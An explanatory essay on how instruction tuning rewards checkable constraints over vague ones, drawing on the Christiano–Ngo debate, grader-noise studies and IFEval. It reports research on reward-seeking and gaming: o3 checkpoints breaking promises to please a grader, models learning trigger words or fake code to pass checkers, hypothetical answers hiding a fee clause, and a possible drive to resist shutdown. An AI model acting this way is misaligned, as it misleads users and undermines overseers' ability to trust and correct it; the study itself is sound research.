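# Does training on checkable instructions weaken the following of vague ones?

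## How models are trained to follow instructions, and why it matters what is graded

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also do what a user asks, such as answering a question, drafting a letter, or keeping to a word limit. Developers build up this ability after the first and largest phase of training, by showing the model examples of good responses and by scoring the responses it writes itself. In the broad sense, instruction tuning is all of this later training, though some researchers use the term only for the part that uses examples. A grader is the person, model, or short program that scores the responses.

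A program can count words without error, but it cannot tell whether a summary is fair to both sides of a dispute. A paid rater often can, though perhaps not after reading dozens of summaries in one afternoon. If training rewards compliance mainly where a grader can confirm it, models might become better at keeping to word limits than at being fair. AI safety researchers care about this because many of the instructions people would most want a powerful system to follow are hard to check.

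### One prompt through four stages

A user might well type, "Explain this contract to my grandmother, in under 150 words, without alarming her." Suppose the contract is for renting a stairlift and lets the company raise the monthly fee after the first year.

Developers first pretrain a model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting it to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model has learned a good deal about contracts and grandmothers, but it continues a prompt instead of answering it, as Verma (2026) notes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning. Given the stairlift prompt, a base model might carry on with "Explain this contract to my landlord, in under 200 words." *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a further-trained version of its model GPT-3,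 gives a real example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT started explaining that people went to the moon. Making a base model larger does not, on its own, solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these later stages of training, Lambert (2026) gave the much larger base model of Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

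Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer by training it to predict good responses to sample prompts, token by token. Human writers, or nowadays mostly other models, produce these responses. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from an Amazon team, used nine million. For the stairlift prompt, someone writes a calm explanation of 140 words that mentions the fee, and training makes each token of it a little more likely. Developers don't score the model's own attempts at this stage. The model learns the word limit and the calm tone in the same way, by imitating an example that has both.

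In preference training, the model writes its own answers, and raters say which of two they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI turned to human preferences because its aims were subjective and "aren't fully captured by simple automatic metrics", so this stage is meant for subjective requirements like the one about the grandmother's nerves. But one score covers the whole answer. A rater may have preferred an answer for its tone, or because it covered every clause, or because it looked thorough, and the choice does not record which. Lambert describes the reward as a proxy at best, and recalls that early systems drifted towards longer answers for marginal gains in preference. Longer answers are more likely to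 break a limit such as "under 150 words".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training moves the model towards the right ones. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. Mathematics and coding suit RLVR best, because a program can compare an answer with a key or run some tests. For the stairlift prompt, one line of code can count the words and return a 1 or a 0. It would also return a 1 for "It's a stairlift contract, nothing to worry about." Verma points out that flattery can't sway a program's grade, but the program can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the accuracy that mattered fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

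Not all developers follow the textbook order of these stages. Chang and colleagues ran preference training last, after six other stages of reinforcement learning. They mostly put stages with more easily gamed rewards later, so that the model would spend less time training against them. The instruction-following stage ran fairly early, even though a model graded the answers against a rubric (a list of yes-or-no criteria written for the prompt). They reported no serious gaming in that stage, which they attributed to instruction following being close to what the model already did. They observed this during training and did not set up a test to catch gaming.

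The later stages of training have also grown. Instruction tuning for OpenAI's InstructGPT used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining. Lambert estimates that training after pretraining used about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and reports that the share has risen steeply since. A flaw in a grader therefore affects more training now than it did in 2022.

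### What a grader can confirm

The task the user wants done in the stairlift prompt is the request, which is to explain the contract to the grandmother. The word limit and the ban on alarming her are constraints, which are conditions on how the answer is written.

Instructions also differ in whether anyone can confirm that a response follows them. An instruction is checkable if a short program can decide whether a response follows it. It is vague if grading it takes judgement, or if it concerns something nobody can confirm at the time of grading. Both constraints and requests can be checkable or vague. For example, "without alarming her" is a vague constraint, and "What is 17 times 23?" is a checkable request.

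| Part of the prompt | A program | A rater | Nobody, at grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in under 150 words" | Confirms it fully | Can count, slowly | – |
| "Explain this contract" | Can search for a few expected words | Can confirm accuracy after reading the contract with care | – |
| "to my grandmother" | Can measure sentence length and rare words | Can guess what an older lay reader would follow | Whether she understood it |
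| "without alarming her" | Can search for frightening words | Can judge the tone | Whether she stayed calm |

The rater's job is harder than the table suggests. Somebody who compares two fluent explanations in a few minutes may not notice that one omits the fee clause, and omitting it is the simplest way to avoid alarming her. The short, soothing answer passes the word count and pleases the rater on tone, but it doesn't give the user what they wanted. The user wanted the fee clause included but never typed "and don't leave out the bad news", because a person wouldn't need to be told. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that increasingly powerful systems would have to follow their operators' intentions, "stated and unstated".

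Developers can make part of a vague request much easier to grade. An expert reads the contract once and lists what any honest explanation must include, and a judge then checks each answer for those points, such as whether it mentions that the fee can rise. This takes an expert's time for each prompt, and the judge can still misread an answer. The checks also don't measure whether the grandmother understood the explanation.

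When measuring a model, it helps to score constraint satisfaction (whether the answer met the conditions) separately from response quality (how well it did the task). IFEval, a widely used benchmark of instruction-following, measures constraint satisfaction on checkable instructions, so a model could score very well on it and still write explanations that its readers couldn't use.

### The worry about easily measured goals

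In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, gave the best-known version of this concern. He argued that machine learning will make easily measured goals easier to pursue, and that what people actually want will fall behind.

His example is a voter called Bob. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever would get his vote. Either method works for any goal whose success shows up quickly and clearly. Helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is different, because vote counts don't show whether the help was any good. The helper can't rely on trial and error and has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

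Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured result. His examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty versus increasing their knowledge. The grandmother, for instance, could come away reassured or informed. When whole institutions pursue such measures, the measures stop tracking the goals they stood for. An automated police force would reduce complaints at first by policing well and eventually, with no clear turning point, by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

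Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, summarized the mechanism as machine learning being "differentially good" at easy-to-measure goals, as long as nobody has found a satisfactory way to make systems pursue what their operators intend. He also fairly complained that Christiano said little in the original about why society could not notice and change course. Christiano did not think the failure he described was the most likely outcome. In the comments, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

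Models that follow instructions seem to avoid this problem. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo (2021) put the decoupling argument to Christiano. He argues that a model trained on a wide enough range of instructions learns to follow instructions in general, and that people can put any goal into words, including goals nobody can measure. If so, what was easy to measure in training need not shape what the model pursues in use.

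The objection is that instruction following is itself graded, and graders reward it most reliably where they can check compliance, as with format, length and explicit constraints. A model might therefore follow vague instructions less faithfully than checkable ones. Christiano answered that it might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly.

### What "weaker" could mean

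"Less faithfully" is loose enough to cover several failures, and evidence for one of them can be no evidence at all for another.

Crowding out means that training on checkable constraints makes the model worse at following the rest of the instruction. For example, after heavy training on word limits, a model that used to mention the stairlift fee might give clipped explanations that omit it. Showing this requires comparing the same model before and after the training, with response quality scored separately from constraint satisfaction. In an early example of a related trade-off, OpenAI found that training only on its customers' tasks made its models worse at some academic language tests, a loss it called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original pretraining text back in prevented most of the loss. That trade-off was between different tasks, whereas crowding out happens within a single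 instruction, so the alignment tax makes crowding out plausible but doesn't show that it occurs.

With undertraining, a model gets better at following both kinds of instruction, but more slowly for vague ones because their reward signal is weaker. Lambert explains that in RLVR, a model can learn from a problem only if its attempts receive different scores. Many developers therefore discard problems that the model always or never solves, and keep those it solves perhaps 20 to 80% of the time. If a model writes ten answers to the stairlift prompt, a word counter can sort them into passes and failures. But if a judge finds all ten reassuring enough, the model cannot learn about tone from them, and if the judge scores them partly at random, training will not push the tone in a consistent direction. Detecting undertraining requires measuring how well the model follows both kinds of instruction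 throughout training. A single test of the finished model cannot distinguish undertraining from crowding out, since either would leave it better at word counts than at tone.

A worse possibility is apparent compliance, where the model learns to look as if it followed the instruction wherever the grader cannot tell the difference. Asked to explain a contract to someone's grandmother, for example, it opens with "There is nothing here for you to worry about" and leaves out the fee clause, and a rater who only skimmed the contract approves. The training grader's scores go up, so the run looks successful. Detecting this requires a better judge than the one used in training, such as a lawyer who reads every clause, or the grandmother a year later when the fee rises. More training against the same grader should slowly help an undertrained model, but it would make this one better at hiding the clause.

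## The theoretical dispute: following instructions or doing what would be rated highly

How often training produces a model that soothes the grandmother and leaves out the fee clause depends partly on what the model learns when it is trained to "follow instructions". Ngo and Christiano argued about this in the comments under Ngo's 2021 post. They were discussing much more capable systems, working on tasks whose results take months or years to appear. But most of their arguments apply to vague instructions too, because in both cases there are things a grader can't confirm.

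### Ngo's decoupling argument

Ngo argued that the more general an AI's abilities are, the easier it is to train towards vague targets, and the weaker the case for expecting it to pursue easily measured ones. He noted that people need only a few examples to do well at an unfamiliar task and can act on vague spoken instructions. He added that an AI would have to reason broadly about many things nobody measures to push a measure like reported crime to a harmful extreme while people tried to stop it. An AI that could do that should also be able to learn subtler and more useful behavior.

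Christiano accepted that such a system would understand what it was doing, but he was concerned about how developers choose it. They don't understand what happens inside a model, so they try things and keep whatever produces good results on what they measure. When Ngo pointed out that people in a new field quickly learn its concepts from verbal instruction and feedback, Christiano replied that the question was what motivates them. A model could know exactly what an honest and calming explanation looks like and still write the answer that raters prefer.

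Ngo argued that developers will mostly train models on short tasks, because feedback on a year-long task comes too slowly. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over a year, so a motive learned on the short task leaves almost everything about the long one undetermined. But developers can teach a model to follow instructions using a huge range of unrelated tasks, where the common element is that the model did what the prompt asked. Ngo expected these examples to specify the idea of following instructions reasonably well. A model that had learned it could take on a new instruction over a longer period, and he saw no strong bias in it towards instructions whose success is easy to measure. He expected that a model told to prevent crime would try to do so, even if no grader had ever scored it on crime.

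One comment in the thread proposed rewarding a model like GPT-3 whenever the human who gave the instruction thinks it has done the task, so the reward already depends on that person's judgment.

### Christiano's reply and what it left open

Christiano's alternative was that a model might do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly, which he called "a very natural version" of following instructions. This disposition is as general as the one Ngo described. A model can learn it from the same range of tasks and carry it over to new instructions and longer periods, so the argument against narrow, task-specific motives doesn't apply to it. If told to prevent crime, such a model would aim for whatever its instructor would later rate as success, and a drop in reported crime might be enough.

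He used prediction as an example. If a system predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes, people would expect it to predict fairly well over 1,000. Similarly, a system trained to earn high rewards across many simulated environments might keep trying to earn something like reward in the real world. It would have generalized successfully to longer tasks, but not from what people can measure to what they can't.

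Ngo conceded a good deal. He had first read Christiano as predicting task-specific errors, such as a model trained to reduce crime ending up wanting to reduce reported crime. He found the general version more plausible, because many different kinds of training could teach it, but had no strong opinion on how likely it was. He added a note to his post that he no longer fully endorsed that section. He still objected that the argument relied on an idea of "natural" generalization that nobody had worked out.

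Christiano agreed that the idea was critical and underexplored. He gave loose estimates of the chance that people who really tried would get a good generalization: at least 25% or 50% when arguing against pessimists, and at most 50% or 75% when arguing against optimists. He also doubted that anyone could compare training methods by their results, since a model with the wrong disposition would also look good over long periods.

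### Why training data can't separate the two

When the grader passes exactly the responses that follow their instructions, a model that aims to follow instructions and a model that aims for a high rating write the same responses and get the same reward, so the reward favors neither. When the grader makes mistakes, the model that aims for a high rating can get more reward, provided it can predict those mistakes. Rewards from a given grader therefore never favor following instructions for their own sake. If a model ends up doing so, something other than the reward must have favored that disposition, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

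Results on checkable instructions give developers the least evidence of whether a model is following instructions or doing what would be rated highly. A word counter hardly ever errs, so a model with either disposition could pass a million word-limit checks, and its perfect record wouldn't show how it treats a vague instruction such as "without alarming her". The two dispositions lead to different behavior on vague instructions, where the grader is easier to fool. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a theory of AI motives discussed below, similarly warns that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use the AI.

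Researchers can still separate the two dispositions by changing what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Both copies should act as the leadership prefers if the model follows its developers' wishes, and as the grader prefers if it seeks a high rating.

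They ran this on checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asked for an odd number, attached data showed a grader rewarding even ones, and a late checkpoint decided to satisfy the grader.

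The run trained for capabilities only, with no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The tasks were about coding and honesty, and none compared vague instructions with checkable ones. The experiment does show that Christiano's disposition can arise in a real training run, to a measurable degree.

A model can learn to appear compliant without knowing that a grader exists. It may pick up reassuring openings simply because they were rewarded. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking, since the model isn't acting on a belief about the grader, but the grandmother misses the fee clause either way.

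### Which disposition does training favor?

Ngo thought following instructions would come first. Early in training a model knows little about its overseers and may have no concept of reward, much as humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. Because the model can see the instruction in its prompt but can't observe people's feedback, he expected its goals to form more around what people ask for than around their feedback. He admitted that a model able to fool people would get more reward by doing so, but expected models to be bad at it for most of training. Christiano replied that models were already picking up on quirks of the labeling process.

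Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then about to join Anthropic, made a related point in Ngo's favor in a November 2025 essay. Humans couldn't evolve to be motivated directly by genetic fitness, because for most of history they had no concept of it. But a language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean during pretraining, before anyone rewards it for either, so later training can build motives from those concepts.

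The o3 checkpoints fit both accounts. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time under one set of beliefs and 24% under the other, a far smaller gap than the late checkpoint's 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though by varying amounts, while its leanings between other parties changed comparatively little. Ngo seems to have been right that sensitivity to the grader is weaker early on, but the later model still became much more sensitive.

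Christiano's argument is more about which disposition scores better. He thought a model that follows instructions regardless of what training rewards would do significantly worse in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, generalized this into a theory in which a motive gains influence over a model to the extent that it causes behavior that training reinforces. Their example is a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent motivated only to write correct code earns less than one that also passes the wrong tests. Training therefore pushes against obedience whenever disobeying an instruction can earn a higher reward.

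But training stops before models reach the highest possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying tricks that would have raised their reward, and so stay closer to how pretraining left them. They also allow that a model might mostly want what its developers intended, and get the rest of its reward from a few bad habits. With the stairlift prompt, for example, the model might really be trying to explain the contract, but also have learned that mentioning a price rise tends to lower its score.

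Developers can also reduce the conflict by rewriting the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. If the grader scores only tone, they can ask for a soothing tone in the prompt and leave out completeness. The model then isn't disobeying when it omits the fee, so the reward doesn't teach it to disobey. This is the idea behind "inoculation prompting", which protects the habit of following instructions but doesn't teach the model to write the complete explanation.

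Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about which disposition is better specified, though they seem to have meant different things by "specified". Ngo was asking whether examples could pin down a concept, and he thought they could for "follow instructions". Christiano was concerned with how clear the concept is to begin with. "What would this person rate highly if we asked them?" has a fairly definite answer, because someone could ask them, while people can argue for a long time about the spirit of an instruction. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds that reward is a simple goal and that pursuing it takes no roundabout reasoning.

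Christiano himself noticed a weakness in this. A model that aims at its rating could be aiming at the judgment in the rater's head, the number in the dataset, or the data that finally updates the model, and these can differ once the model can interfere with any of them. When there is no rater, as in most ordinary use, it isn't clear what the model would be aiming at. Arguments about scoring therefore support his side much more than arguments about specification do.

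### Measurements cheap enough to train on

Some of the disagreement was about cost. Ngo called a measurement type one if it is cheap enough to use as feedback in training, and type two if it is good enough for people to judge whether a system already in use is doing its job. A rater who spends three minutes comparing two explanations of the stairlift contract provides a type-one measurement. For a type-two measurement, the company offering the explanations could pay a lawyer to check 200 of them against the contracts, or wait a year and count the customers who complain that nobody warned them about the fee. Another commenter guessed that developers could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on type-two feedback, since they need it once rather than at every step of training.

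The gap between training and evaluation supports Ngo's optimism. A model that has learned to satisfy three-minute raters has had no practice at satisfying the lawyer, so the lawyer should notice its omissions. If it does well with the lawyer, few motives other than a real tendency to follow instructions would explain it. The wider the gap, the fewer bad motives could lead to high scores in both training and evaluation. Ngo expected the evaluation of the most powerful systems to become enormous, with whole academic disciplines studying their effects for years.

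Christiano expected a much smaller gap. He thought that collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans for training was quite realistic. More importantly, developers try several training methods and keep the ones whose models do well on type-two measurements. He also thought that type-one and type-two measurements differed mostly in degree, whereas people can't even cleanly define what they really want. A model might therefore generalize easily from a rater to a lawyer without getting any closer to giving an explanation that the grandmother understands.

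Ngo replied that selection over years is a very weak force compared with deliberate design and quick experiments. If the company hires its lawyer once a year, it gets one chance a year to pick a model that fools her. But if it hires her every week and adjusts the training each time, her verdicts become training feedback, and the company needs someone else to check whether they are still reliable.

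Mallen and Shlegeris take a position between these two. They argue that a model that cares only about its training reward no longer has the best chance of being released when developers first test models on something they weren't trained on. An occasional careful audit of how a model follows vague instructions could therefore matter a great deal, as long as developers keep the audit out of training.

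### An illustration: a grader that is right 60% of the time

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of an unreliable grader. Suppose the user drops the word limit and asks for the contract "in five numbered points, without alarming her". The grader gives one mark for the five points and one for the tone. It is always right about the points but right about the tone only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are random.

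An answer with five points always gets the first mark, and an answer without them never does, so including them adds 1 mark. A calm answer gets the second mark 60% of the time, and an alarming answer gets it by mistake 40% of the time. Doing the vague part well therefore adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 marks on average, a fifth as much.

This difference has a name, Youden's index or J, which is the rate at which a grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what it does to a common form of RLVR, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. If p is the share of bad answers, they found that it changes at the rate

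dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of each training step and σ is the spread of the rewards. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. If it is exactly zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative, the bad answers take over. As long as J stays positive, random errors change how long learning takes and not where it ends.

In the example, if each part is trained on its own mark and half the answers are bad at the start, the equation predicts that tone will take about six times as long as the numbered points to reach one bad answer in ten, and over thirteen times as long to reach one in a hundred. Vague instructions fall further behind checkable ones as the model becomes more reliable, so a developer who stops training once the checkable scores level off would ship a model that is undertrained on vague ones.

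In most experiments, models can learn from a very noisy grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, which gives the same J of 0.2. The model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst. Other studies found that random errors lowered the final score when the amount of training was fixed, in one case by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Because every real training run has a limited budget, slower learning can easily lead to worse performance.

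Random grading errors don't reward an alarming tone. If the grader adds the two marks together, an answer that gets both parts right still has the highest expected score, 1.6. But the parts can compete, for example when five short points leave no room for a gentle introduction. Five alarming points have an expected score of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for a calm explanation in ordinary paragraphs. A model that can't manage both will give up the calm tone, so a noisy grader could turn undertraining into crowding out.

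### The same grader with a weakness for length

Now suppose that the grader also gives the tone mark to any long answer. It may be a tired rater who takes length as a sign of care. Short answers still get random errors, so the average tone marks look like this:

| Answer | Random errors only | Every long answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Short and calm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Short and alarming | 0.4 | 0.4 |
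| Long and calm | 0.6 | 1 |
| Long and alarming | 0.4 | 1 |

If a tenth of the model's first answers are long, and half of the long and half of the short ones are calm, the grader's accuracy falls from 60% to 59% and J falls from 0.2 to 0.18. A test before training would suggest that the grader had barely changed. But because the grader passes every long answer, writing at length raises the average tone mark from 0.5 to 1, while being calm raises it by only 0.2, so the model learns to write long answers. Once all its answers are long, J is zero and being calm no longer raises the mark, so more training with this grader won't help. If long answers also happen to be more alarming, say because they go through every penalty clause, the training makes the tone worse.

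This is apparent compliance, and it takes only a feature that the grader mistakes for success and that the model can produce on demand.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors like these on sums with several decimal numbers, where the right answer was always known. In one run, the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly". The smaller of the two main models learned to open with that word, but its reasoning stayed mostly correct, and it ended at 64.3% accuracy, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word was "python" instead, the model began writing what looked like computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%.

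The results depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature and whether that feature tended to occur with correct answers. The initial error rate predicted the results poorly. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one on either side. Accepting them on only one side produced fewer errors at first but led to worse results.

The paper also tested length, and the results were milder than the stairlift illustration suggests. The checker passed any response whose length fell within a certain range. Mostly this delayed learning, because the range was hard for the model to hit. Wider ranges did more harm, and so did ranges near 300, about the length the model settled on without the check. "Any long answer" is a very wide range and should be easy to hit, so it might do more harm too, but the paper didn't test it. The experiments also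 used arithmetic, so the results may not apply to instructions about tone.

One remedy that Egashira and colleagues tested bears on Ngo's and Christiano's argument about cost. They replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step of training. In the runs that had stalled, the model now mostly caught up, though later. In the "python" run, they had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work. For the stairlift company, this suggests that having a lawyer grade a tenth of the explanations might rescue the fee clause, though customers would probably still get long letters. The lawyer's grades would also become part of the training, so they could no longer serve as an independent check.

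### Instruction-following as a safety plan

The dispute has become more practical since 2021, because following instructions is now close to being the plan for making AI safe. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, argues that developers will probably rely on it for their first human-level systems. He considers it easier than giving an AI good values of its own, and it lets the developers stay in charge. He has become less confident that it is easy. Developers train current models towards several aims at once, including refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems, and he worries that strong optimization for correct answers could interfere with the others. A model trained only to carry out its latest instruction would also have a reason to resist the next one, including an instruction to shut down. His tentative fix is a ranked list of standing orders, with obeying a shutdown first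 and the current task last.

Herd mostly looks at what could go wrong even if training succeeds in making instruction-following the model's strongest goal. But some of his safeguards are themselves vague instructions. He suggests telling the AI to do what its user means and to check first, by predicting the likely results of any major request. A program can confirm that the AI asked before acting, but not that its prediction was candid. If models follow vague instructions less faithfully than checkable ones, these safeguards are weaker too.

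Carlsmith thinks an AI can follow instructions safely even if its concepts are somewhat wrong. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the AI were trying to make the world as schmonest as possible, small differences could be disastrous. But if the AI only uses schmonesty to rule out actions, the concept has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones about as well as honesty would. He compares this to recognizing photographs of cats, which image classifiers do well enough even though they misclassify some images that wouldn't fool a person. Drawing the most catlike picture possible would require a much more exact concept of a cat.

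That is a good reason not to insist on perfection, but it answers only part of the grading objection. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs that seize power or resist correction, and an AI can avoid both and still leave the fee out of a letter. He also explicitly assumes accurate training data when he compares instruction-following with recognizing cats. He accepts some errors in unfamiliar cases, provided the graders got the familiar ones right. A grader that passes every long answer supplies inaccurate data, so the model learns a concept that is already wrong on the training examples.

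Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes what the remaining failure could look like in systems that do AI research. The main near-term concern it raises is that "they only try to perform well in ways that can be checked", and so fail to help people manage further AI development safely. The systems could fail in this way without rebelling, by doing good work only on tasks that are scored, because many questions in safety research have no score.

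In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger argues that how hard alignment is depends on whether people can still check what models do. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, judged most models of late 2025 to be pretty well aligned, since people could understand what they were doing by reading their outputs and correct the problems they found. He expects this to get much harder once systems do things too complex for a person to follow, because nobody will have reliable judgments to train on. Even for the 2025 models, though, people could check only in the sense that a careful reader with enough time could do it. Much of training depends instead on readers like the rater with three minutes per contract, or on models standing in for them.

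Hubinger also proposes a way to use easily graded behavior to improve the rest. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on invented documents describing an AI that flatters reward models and listing its habits. They then rewarded the model for some of the habits, and it adopted the others without being rewarded for them. Hubinger suggests describing a well-behaved AI in the same way and rewarding only the traits that are easiest to oversee, in the hope that the model also adopts the harder ones. If that worked for instructions, training on numbered points could make a model better at not alarming people. The habits in the experiment were bad ones, though, and each raised the score the model predicted a reward model would give, whereas telling a grandmother about the fee might lower it.

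## What published training recipes reward

Language model developers face the same choice of graders as the stairlift company, and several have published what they chose. In 2022, InstructGPT's reward came entirely from people's preferences, apart from some technical corrections. Developers later switched to programs for grading the instructions that a program can check, and by mid-2026 some had added model judges for some of the rest.

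### What InstructGPT's labelers graded

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. It asked them to do their best to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model was therefore not trained on the vaguest prompts.

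Milder cases of ambiguity stayed in the training data. Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and 26.3% as containing explicit constraints, not counting safety constraints. These figures are rough because OpenAI changed the categories during the project and some prompts lack labels for some categories. An explicit constraint can be vague, like "without alarming her", so the share of prompts with a constraint that a program could check was probably below 26.3%.

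For each answer, the labeler gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes-or-no fields. In one field they recorded whether the answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction, and in another whether it failed to follow the instruction at all. Other fields covered problems such as invented facts, harmful advice and violent content.

It would be easy to assume that these fields became the reward, but OpenAI used them to describe and evaluate the answers. The reward model learned from a separate step, in which the labeler ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. For each pair, training reduces

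loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's, whatever the reason for the preference.

OpenAI encouraged labelers to declare a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, and left the tied pairs out of training. If a labeler can't tell which of two soothing explanations is more honest and calls it a tie, the reward model learns nothing about honesty from that pair. If one explanation has a neater layout, the labeler might rank it higher for that reason, and the pair would then train the reward model to give neater layouts higher scores.

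OpenAI also dropped an early question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained sexual or violent content. These are much easier to answer by reading the text, but an explanation that leaves a pensioner with a rising bill would pass both checks.

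The labelers' priorities also changed between training and testing. In training, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, because the reverse would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluations, since truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". The written guidance for those evaluations covered vague requirements quite well. It defined helpfulness as following the user's intention, including answering the question the user meant to ask, and warned against long, rambling answers. But the labelers had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler could understand a prompt differently from the person who wrote it.

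### IFEval and its 25 kinds of instruction

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test built around instructions that a program can check, partly because human grading was slow, expensive and hard for other researchers to reproduce. Zhou, Lu and colleagues also considered using a model as the judge, but it could be biased or wrong. They gave "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction whose standard is too unclear to grade consistently.

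Their benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of instruction in nine groups. A model may have to write at least a certain number of words, include or avoid given keywords, answer only in lowercase letters, use an exact number of bullet points, or use no commas. Zhou and colleagues chose types that they thought were either easy to verify or common in real use, so some may have been included mainly for ease of verification. They made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three instructions to a basic task, such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

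Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". The strict check requires exactly those words at the end, so a response that puts them in bold fails because the formatting adds asterisks. A looser check tests eight versions of the response: the original, and copies without the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. The response passes if any version passes. This prevents a harmless "Sure, here it is:" at the top from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that is over the length limit if removing the first line makes it short enough. Zhou and colleagues noted that very few instructions are completely checkable, since there are always edge cases.

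One of the paper's two sample prompts asks for a funny, memorable name for a time zone that is five minutes and 28 seconds ahead of UTC. The model must first repeat the request word for word. The sample response does, then suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28". A program can confirm the repetition, but IFEval doesn't score whether the name is funny. The other prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer uses about a dozen, so the limit hardly tests anything.

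These limitations are minor in a benchmark that measures only constraint satisfaction, but they matter more when developers use the same list of constraints to decide what to teach a model.

### From benchmark to reward

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that many technical reports have a section on improving how well models follow checkable instructions, most commonly by generating synthetic training data. For its Nemotron-4 340B model, NVIDIA combined synthetic instructions with constraints from the list in the IFEval test. This can be done without copying any test prompts, but the model is still trained on the kinds of constraint that the test contains.

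The Allen Institute for AI went further with Tülu 3 and used such checks as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a new final stage of training, RLVR, for skills with verifiable answers, and gives mathematics and "precise instruction following" as examples. One dataset released for this stage is called RLVR-IFeval. The preference stage before it also had a dataset for precise instruction following, so some of its data was about explicit constraints too.

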